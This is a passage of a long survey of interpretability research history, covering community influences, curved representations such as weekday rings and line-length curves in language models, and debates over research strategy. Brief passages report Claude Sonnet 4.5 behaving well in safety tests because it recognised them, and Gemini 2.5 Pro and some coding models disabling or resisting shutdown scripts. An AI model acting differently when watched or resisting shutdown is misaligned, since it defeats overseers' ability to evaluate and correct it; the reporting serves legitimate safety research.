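The strongest evidence that money and social networks matter comes from another part of interpretability, where Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, compared two communities that studied language models in similar ways but had different origins and backers.

The older community worked in natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers handle language. From about 2016, its members examined neurons, trained probes, mapped attention and studied the geometry of word vectors. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main NLP conference added a track for their work in 2020.

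The newer community grew out of the Circuits articles. Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish that work from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability in computer vision, not from topology or manifold capacity. In 2021, his group turned to language models, which academics had been studying with comparable methods for years. Many newcomers came from AI safety and had no background in machine learning. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on internet forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, so newcomers and academics often did not read each other's work. Academics complained that the newcomers were reinventing probing.

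Within a few years, academics began describing their own research as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to the newer community's energy and resources, including millions of dollars in grants from charities associated with effective altruism. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and academics needed students and grants. The two communities' methods overlapped so much that a difference in methods cannot easily explain why academics adopted the newer community's name and reading list.

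This is an insider's account, since both authors had published in the older community. They also sorted researchers partly by their professional networks, so it is unsurprising that networks explain so much. The communities also differed in their work. The discovery of induction heads, for example, explained how pairs of attention heads work together, where earlier research had mostly described heads one at a time. But the case shows that a well-funded group can set a field's vocabulary without first refuting other researchers.

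The same history also contains evidence against the third explanation, because in NLP, doubts about the usefulness of geometry came before the competition for money. NLP researchers became enthusiastic about geometry after word vectors became popular in 2013, but their enthusiasm faded before mechanistic interpretability reached language models. By 2016, critics had noticed that some striking properties of word vectors did not predict how well a model using them would perform. In 2017, Mimno and Thompson found that the vectors' arrangement depended heavily on word frequency rather than meaning. Researchers kept the part they could use, adding and subtracting directions, and it later became the basis of steering.

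### Where newcomers start

Training and software did most to reinforce the preference for features after 2020. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, has been a main route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning since 2021. ARENA, a course for aspiring safety researchers, teaches them to analyse the internal workings of transformers. It uses TransformerLens, a software library begun by Nanda, which lets users record or replace a language model's activations with a few lines of code. Neuronpedia lets people inspect features without writing any code. Part of Geiger's grant from Open Philanthropy paid for open course materials and a mentoring scheme.

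These explain why a student who arrived in 2023 was likely to choose features, but they cannot explain the same choice in *Zoom In*, which appeared before any of them existed. The student could patch an attention head in the first week and ask an experienced researcher about the result. Theorists also trained students, and the NSF and Simons teams planned summer schools, but students of theory learned to prove theorems about networks in general.

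Courses and guides also determine what newcomers read. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. Someone who relied on them could miss the earlier NLP research and would have little reason to look for studies of manifolds in vision models or in the brain.

Interpretability researchers missed some useful earlier work. In 2019, the Simons Foundation publicised research by Ila Fiete and colleagues on cells that track the direction of an animal's head. The cells' joint activity traces out a ring whose positions can be named, much like the loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1. Five years later, Tim Davidson wrote on Twitter that he was watching interpretability researchers "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies in real time", and recommended earlier work that would let them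 "skip some steps".

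## The return of curved representations, 2024 to 2026

Curved shapes returned to interpretability through the tools of feature research. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (May 2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for features that need more than one dimension and found circular ones.

### Days and months on a circle

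Engels and colleagues called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that never occur together. If latitude and longitude can each vary without the other, they are two features, even if a model stores them in the same plane. A circle is irreducible. If the first coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 1, the second must be 0, and rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence.

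An SAE is likely to represent such a circle with many similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary directions that pointed roughly the same way, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes for irreducibility. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. Each formed a ring in calendar order. Mistral 7B had similar rings for days and months.

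To find out whether models use the rings, the researchers asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 had the rings but did no better than guessing, so a ring alone doesn't mean a model can calculate with it. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation for the day or month in the question to another day's or month's position on the ring, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer from a question about the other day or month. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the ring, and found that the angle encoded the day.

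They couldn't explain why they had found so few other multidimensional features that made sense to a person.

### Counting characters along a curve

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where each line breaks, although it receives only numbered tokens, not an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Anthropic first published the study, which Olah co-authored, in October 2025.

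In the paper's main example, the current line is 42 characters long and the limit is 50. The next word should be "aluminum", but a space and eight letters would bring the line to 51, so Claude has to start a new line.

The researchers began with an attribution graph containing features that fired for ranges of line length, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. They found ten such features, usually with two active at a time, and suspected that the overlapping ranges were pieces of one continuous curve. When they averaged Claude's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe could also predict the count, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The probe result alone might have led someone to conclude that Claude stores the count along a single direction.

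Deleting the curve's subspace from an early layer seriously harmed Claude's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Claude broke the line, even when only the six dimensions were changed.

A simplified version with a circle shows why a curve is useful here. Suppose a model places the count i at the angle iδ and the line width k at the angle kδ. If it rotates the counts by 5δ and takes the dot product with the width, the result is

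cos((i + 5 − k)δ)

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. With both numbers on a straight line, the model could only multiply i by k, and that product keeps rising with i whatever the width is.

Some of Claude's attention heads perform a version of this rotation. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between a count and a width was at most about 0.25. In the space where one of these heads compares them, it was close to 1 when the width was slightly greater than the count. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

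Claude's later layers represent the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a plane can separate the words that fit from those that don't. DiCarlo and Cox had proposed a similar arrangement for the brain in 2007, but in Claude, researchers could identify both quantities and change one, the space left, to see whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also used their account to mislead Claude. Some of the heads attend to "@@", which serves as a delimiter in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text drew these heads away from the line breaks and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, but several besides "@@" that are common in code also disrupted the prediction.

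Gurnee and colleagues had first attempted the task with probes and patching alone and made no progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for until they had studied the features. But they warned of a "complexity tax" on stopping at the features, since ten features and all their interactions are harder to follow than one curve and a rotation. Researchers had worked in the same order on the curve detectors in InceptionV1, naming the individual detectors before recognising that they formed a loop.

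A later experiment suggests that an idealised curve is an incomplete description of the model's representation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares ways of training a model to break lines. Training on the task itself left an average error of 4.6 characters, compared with 7.3 for training the activations towards an idealised helix and 8.4 for training them towards an evenly spaced line. In the original model, the helix had an R² of only 0.18 over counts from 20 to 300.

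### Adding six to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't turn halfway round the month circle, though that would be the obvious way to use the circle.

The addition uses different circles. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at n/T of a full turn, so adding numbers means adding their turns and dropping any whole turns.

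| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Sum of turns | Position of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 14/10 | 4/10 |
| 20 | 6/20 | 8/20 | 14/20 | 14/20 |

The first three circles determine only the last digit. Llama also has circles with periods of 20, 50 and 100, which distinguish 14 from 24 or 94.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in the feedforward block of layer 18, about 0.2% of that block. The neurons fall into groups, each of which writes to the circle of one period. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the block instead reduced it to 86%.

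Patching activations between tasks gave direct evidence of the intermediate sum. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February". In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it complete an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. The periods of all six circles divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. If answers that differ by 100 are counted as correct, the patch produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. It never produced a month. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, patching often produced the right sum, so the error in those cases was in converting the sum to a month.

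The researchers could also steer the answers by changing positions on the number circles, but only after making the circles ten times their normal size. They took this as a sign that other parts of the activation matter too.

These results narrow the role of the rings that Engels and colleagues found. Moving the day in the question changed the answer, which shows that the ring carries the input. Engels and colleagues went further and called the rings the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a ring for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 has computed the sum. The two groups studied different models, so Mistral may work differently.

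Models may also differ in how they add plain numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes numbers arranged on a helix in GPT-J and repeats its tests on two other models. The helix fitted the sum less well in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that this model uses a modified method.

### What an SAE does to a curve

An SAE can add up directions but has no way to store a ring as a single item. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguished three possible outcomes. Suppose the weekdays lie on a ring away from the origin, with coordinates (2 + cos θ, 2 + sin θ):

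- In compact capture, two features lie along the two axes. Both are active for every day, and their strengths give the position.
- In shattering, each day has its own feature, and only one is active at a time.
- In dilution, many overlapping features each cover part of the ring, and no small group covers all of it.

The SAE's penalty on activity can favour shattering if the dictionary has room for the extra features. At θ = 0, for example, the point is (3, 2). The penalty is proportional to 3 + 2 = 5 if two features along the axes represent the point, but only to √13 ≈ 3.6 if a single feature points directly at it.

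In artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, compact capture worked best when the SAE could use around four features at once. Bhalla and colleagues also trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution, with reconstruction of a curve taking many more features than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same final digit, and others responded to the decade.

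Someone reading the labels of such features one at a time can miss the shape. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example about rhyme in which the labels don't show that the curve encodes word endings.

Putting the pieces back together requires a way to tell which features belong to the same curve. Engels and colleagues had grouped directions that point the same way, but the two features in compact capture are perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each feature gets a value s_i of 1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and the model fits the probability of each combination:

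p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The term h_i accounts for how often feature i fires overall. J_ij measures the direct link between features i and j. It is positive if they fire together, as in compact capture, and negative if they exclude each other, as in shattering. A strong link of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same curve.

This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The comparison with rival grouping methods covered only three known curves, with three features for each. Bhalla and colleagues call the recovery unreliable because features that respond to several things blur the pattern.

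Naitzat and colleagues used topology to measure the shape of raw activations in small classifiers. Researchers who later applied topological data analysis to language models found that raw activations gave limited insight, so they too analysed SAE features.

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that curvature explains some well-known failures of SAEs, such as finding different features on each run and steering poorly with single features. This may be partly true, but curvature can't be the whole explanation. In the *AxBench* comparison, a simple difference between averages, which is itself a straight direction, beat SAE features at detecting concepts.

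### Steering along the curve

Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, so steering between two points on a ring takes the activations off the ring. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(25.7°) ≈ 0.90 from the centre. For days three apart, such as Monday and Thursday, the angle is 154.3 degrees and the midpoint is only cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, in a region where no day lies.

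Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered around the ring instead. They averaged layer 28 activations in Llama 3.1 8B for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved along it. Probability then passed through the days in order, from Monday to Thursday. On the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, an effect the researchers called "teleportation".

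They scored each path by how far the model's outputs strayed from those it gives without intervention. Lower scores are better.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also searched for activations that would produce the orderly outputs, and the resulting paths bent much like the fitted curve. For weekdays, the match had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

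The curve's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Both paths end at the same point, so someone who only wants the answer "Thursday" gains nothing from the curve. The curve also passes through the model's real averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so natural outputs are expected there, and the stretches between the days are a harder test.

A second demonstration used video of the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car has to build up momentum to escape a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame and found that its encoder represented the car's positions along a curve. The curve bends back on itself, so some distant positions have similar activations. They then moved the activations in 20 steps from a lower position to one near the goal at the top of the hill, either along the curve or in a straight line. The decoded pictures showed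 the car moving smoothly up the hill when the activations followed the curve. With the straight line, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place and then jumped to the end.

The statistics are weaker evidence than the pictures. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between "behaviours", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated each behaviour from how close the activation was to the average activation for each position, so some of the correlation results from that calculation.

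*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when a language model has to match a target distribution of numbers. Wurgaft co-wrote it, so this isn't an independent replication. Many of the researchers behind the work on steering, SAEs and addition are based at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and has an interest in showing that better geometry gives better control. The company has published code for all three studies, and the addition result goes somewhat against its interest, since it shows that a model can represent the months as a circle but compute the sum elsewhere.

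Wurgaft and colleagues note that they tested only concepts whose order they already knew and which the model names directly in its answer. They haven't shown that refusal or flattery, which people would more often want to control, has a curve to steer along.

### Seven spokes

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the parts of the weekday ring that lie between the days. The researchers did the work outside Goodfire, in a fellowship at Pivotal Research. They fitted the ring in Llama 3.1 8B by much the same method as Wurgaft and colleagues, but moved the activations at layer 2 instead of layer 28.

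Moving along the ring at layer 2 changed the output in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change between days. At layer 28 the change was smoother, as Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. Late activations translate almost directly into output probabilities, whereas the layers after layer 2 can still amplify or suppress a small difference. Smooth steering near the output is therefore poor evidence that the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

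Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that the points between days on the ring might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, as if the ring were a continuous clock. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at a train's departure time by about a minute, whereas an equally strong push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

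Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations between the days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one of the two days but moved towards the centre. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. Gupta and colleagues describe the weekdays as seven spokes.

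If they are right, a feature for each day describes the weekdays better than a ring does, and it is not an error for an SAE to split the ring into separate features. They caution that weekdays were especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven, and that the model's tendency to output weekday names accounts for much of the stepped pattern. Character counts are a better candidate for a continuous curve. Probes for the count in Claude typically missed by about five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap.

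### Compared with the older measures

The new shapes share little except vocabulary with what geometers measured in the 2010s. Bhalla and colleagues cite Chung, Cohen and their co-authors for the word "manifold", but describe their use of it as partly convention and partly hope. Unlike capacity and Betti numbers, the weekday ring and the character curve each represent one concept in one model. A person can say what a position on either shape means, and researchers can change that position and check the model's answer.

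Researchers have gained this precision but lost coverage. Anyone with the activations can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer, but fitting a curve usually requires knowing the order of its points in advance. That order is easy to specify for months and character counts, but not for sarcasm. Gurnee and colleagues found that their approach took a lot of researchers' time, and they expected it to become difficult for concepts without an obvious scale.

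### What is left of the linear hypothesis

Engels and colleagues divided the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that every feature lies along a single line and the claim that a model's activations are sums of a few such features. The rings they found contradict only the first claim. An early version of their paper started a debate about the word "linear", and they came to agree that a ring is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat subspace, but not in the sense of having a single dimension.

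Bhalla and colleagues go further and see meaningful distances along a curve as directly at odds with the hypothesis that features are directions. Yet their formal model still adds features together, by summing one point from each of several manifolds, and it reduces to that hypothesis when every manifold is a ray. Wurgaft and colleagues want researchers who steer models to search for the right geometry instead of the right direction.

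Much of this disagreement is about wording. If a ring counts as a feature, the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, is false, but the weak form survives. Evidence that features don't combine by addition would be a more serious challenge, because SAEs, steering vectors and attribution graphs all depend on it.

Gupta and colleagues, who are critics of the ring, provide evidence for the hypothesis on this point. They took excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days by roughly the same vector. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the typical spread of the activations for any one day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius.

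## What the episode suggests about choosing research problems

Olah gave up on topology years before anyone found the days of the week arranged in a ring inside a language model. He had to choose between topology and directions without knowing what either would eventually explain. Researchers call this kind of judgement "research taste", meaning the ability to tell in advance which problems and approaches will produce useful results.

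### Learning to judge problems

In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (80,000 Hours), Olah distinguished taste in choosing problems from technique, or skill at carrying out the work. He thought taste was probably harder to develop because feedback is slow. A researcher may have to finish a project to learn whether it was worth starting. As a shortcut, he suggested listing problems that might be important and asking a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. If the researcher and mentor disagree about a problem, they can discuss it, or the researcher can run the experiment to find out.

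A mentor's rating of an idea is only a quick substitute for seeing how the research turns out, and it may repeat the field's current opinion. Olah also advised people to look for ideas that the field undervalues, as an investor does when trying to beat the market. His own bet was that people could understand neural networks with enough effort. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the conventional wisdom for decades was that this was impossible. Many mentors would therefore probably have given Olah's idea a low score.

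In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) uses "taste" more broadly, to include judging which odd results to pursue and which experiments will distinguish between two hypotheses. He compares learning it to training a network on very little data. A researcher can learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to learn whether the problem was a good choice. To learn more from each case, he recommends predicting a mentor's answer before hearing it and writing down in advance why an idea seems promising. He also warns that people usually become confident in their intuitions long before they are reliable.

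### Practical tasks or full understanding

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future, more capable AI and measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models. It develops complicated methods only if simple ones fail.

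The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in safety tests, but only because it had become better at recognising them. When Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. One objection is that the vector itself might have contained something related to misbehaviour. The DeepMind team thought this unlikely but important to check.

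The team's own experience with SAEs supported the same conclusion. For much of 2024, the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few active features. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It learned much more from practical tests, such as comparing SAE probes with ordinary ones.

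Google DeepMind's researchers still allow curiosity-driven projects, but they aim to know within two weeks whether an idea is working. They then look for a way to test their findings, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. For instance, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

The DeepMind team acknowledges that Lindsey's group works differently. One project he supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", and its members explored for a month or two before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data looked like an "assistant" direction. They came up with practical tests only afterwards, such as whether the direction could make a model harder to jailbreak. Starting with a practical test might have led nowhere. The DeepMind team attributes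 the group's success to its research taste and access to new models, and expects most readers to lack these advantages. A time limit may therefore keep people with poor taste from wasting months, but it doesn't help them choose which idea to try first.

A few days later, Gao (2025) published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defended the goal of fully understanding networks. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He argued that a safety method may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it works, especially since future AI will probably differ greatly from current models.

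Gao also argued that ambitious work already has good measures of progress. The Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team found these circuits in new models trained to be easier to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-2 has an equally simple explanation. Gao also reported that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, and conceded that full understanding might be impossible.

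One reader of Gao's post argued that answering even one question about a network with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else that could change the answer. The backup heads in the Mary and John circuit show why this is difficult, since they take over only when other heads are missing. Olah was more hopeful in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He suggested that interpretability might be "merely very hard but not impossible", and guessed that an interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel.

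Bau (2025) offered a different defence of ambitious work in *In Defense of Curiosity*, adapted from his reply to Nanda at a NeurIPS workshop. He compared pragmatic interpretability to making spectacles in seventeenth-century Venice, which was enormously useful. In his account, Galileo then used Venetian glass to look at the sky for no practical reason, and found evidence that the Earth is a planet like the others. A reader objected that Galileo had hoped to shed light on questions he had studied for years, and Bau agreed and revised the story. The revised version supports curiosity guided by an important question, which is close to what the DeepMind team recommends for exploratory projects. However, it is a single success chosen in hindsight, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such curiosity fails.

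Goodfire uses geometry to argue for basic science. It compares studying a network's computations without understanding its representations to working out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. As evidence of practical value, it reports finding a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers as a curve inside a model of epigenetic data. In *Intentional Design*, Goodfire says it wants to use interpretability to steer model training. Its scientific and commercial interests therefore coincide, so its example is less helpful to a researcher who has to choose between them.

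The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers will choose such work because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the opposite worry. Methods that look inside a network have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so research survives if it competes successfully, even if it explains nothing. Some proxy tasks avoid this problem by testing understanding directly. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal had to discover it.

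*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which AI assistants are trained to interpret other models. One such assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts that people can inspect, then uses the list to predict the model's behaviour. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can read them, whether or not they solve superposition.

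### Five lessons and their exceptions

One rule that the shift from geometry to features suggests is to prefer problems with units that people can check one at a time. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 support this rule, because each neuron the circuits group understood helped it understand the next. But checkable units are not enough, since people can check SAE features individually too, and they still performed worse than simpler methods.

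Researchers who check units separately can also miss what the units represent together. Goodfire's curve for rhymes with "-ore" takes 23 SAE features to rebuild. One is labelled as the word "Horde" in games and fantasy, and another as words containing "Port", so a researcher could confirm many of them one by one without noticing the rhyme.

Another possible rule is to prefer descriptions that suggest an experiment on the network. The attribution graph for Dallas suggested one, and swapping in the California features worked as the researchers had hoped. But ROME could change a fact by editing layers where causal tracing had not located it, so a successful experiment did not confirm the explanation that had suggested it. An experiment is more informative when it would probably fail if the explanation were wrong.

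Research into a model's behaviour need not involve the network's internals. A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that Gemini was confused about which instruction had priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

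A clean result in two dimensions is more useful if it still matters in larger networks. Olah's disc and ring are a good reason to distrust such results, because extra width removes the obstacle he found. The pentagon of five features in *Toy Models of Superposition* was also two-dimensional, but it helped to explain why neurons have several meanings. Superposition still matters in wider networks because extra width greatly increases the number of nearly perpendicular directions available for it. A researcher can often work out how width will affect a small example before spending years on it.

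Researchers still disagree about how much small models can tell them about larger ones. Google DeepMind's team thinks exploration in toy models or GPT-2 small too easily turns up quirks that won't generalise, and wants a stronger justification before starting such projects. Gao expects that researchers would learn how to understand GPT-2 by fully understanding a model the size of GPT-1.

Olah's career also suggests that researchers should be ready to drop their own approaches. He stopped working on topology after publishing theorems about it. The DeepMind team similarly made SAEs a lower priority after working on them for much of a year. But the circuits group's study of the curve family took months instead of the week the group expected. A strict two-week limit would have cut short the most thorough study of a circuit in a vision model, although the DeepMind team would allow an extension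 if there were signs of progress.

The history supports giving up a method more clearly than it supports giving up a question. Gurnee and colleagues dropped their first method for studying how Claude breaks lines but kept the problem, and succeeded by starting from features. Google DeepMind's team also recommends changing methods while keeping a hard problem, with two weeks for each approach.

The last lesson is that an abandoned approach has not necessarily been refuted. The clearest example is the return of curved representations, which shows that geometry was not a dead end. Most of the field had moved on when few people had tested whether positions on a curve could explain a trained network's behaviour. By contrast, Hanin and Rolnick's evidence against region counts as an explanation of why depth helps still stands. Anyone reviving an old approach should therefore find out whether it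 failed a test or was never tested.

The same caution applies to SAEs, which Google DeepMind's team still considers a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for. Researchers supervised by the team were using SAEs to study why models make up facts, and they came across features that fire on people or things the model recognises. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance about simple questions.

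### What one episode can support

All five lessons draw on cases that people already knew had succeeded or failed, and which cases count as successes depends on when people judge them. In 2021, nameable neurons seemed to have been a better choice than geometry. By 2025, the SAE results had made nameable units look less powerful, and a year later the work on curves suggested that researchers had neglected geometry for too long. Someone who drew a firm rule at any of these points would soon have had to revise it.

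We also don't know what Olah would have found if he had spent ten years developing geometric tools, or how many other researchers left topology for ideas that failed. Interviewers rarely ask about those careers, and even Olah told 80,000 Hours that many of the things he tried early on "didn't work very well". In Nanda's analogy, the episode is a single training example, subject to selection bias.

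Predictions made in advance would be better evidence. A long-standing sceptic who commented on Google DeepMind's post called the disappointing outcome of mechanistic interpretability "entirely foreseeable". The sceptic had left interpretability out of a list of open problems in AI safety in 2021, which gives the claim more weight than hindsight alone would. But the prediction concerned interpretability in general, so it can't show whether directions were a better choice than geometry. To test that, researchers would need to collect many written ratings of specific problems, like those in Olah's exercise, and compare them with the results years later.
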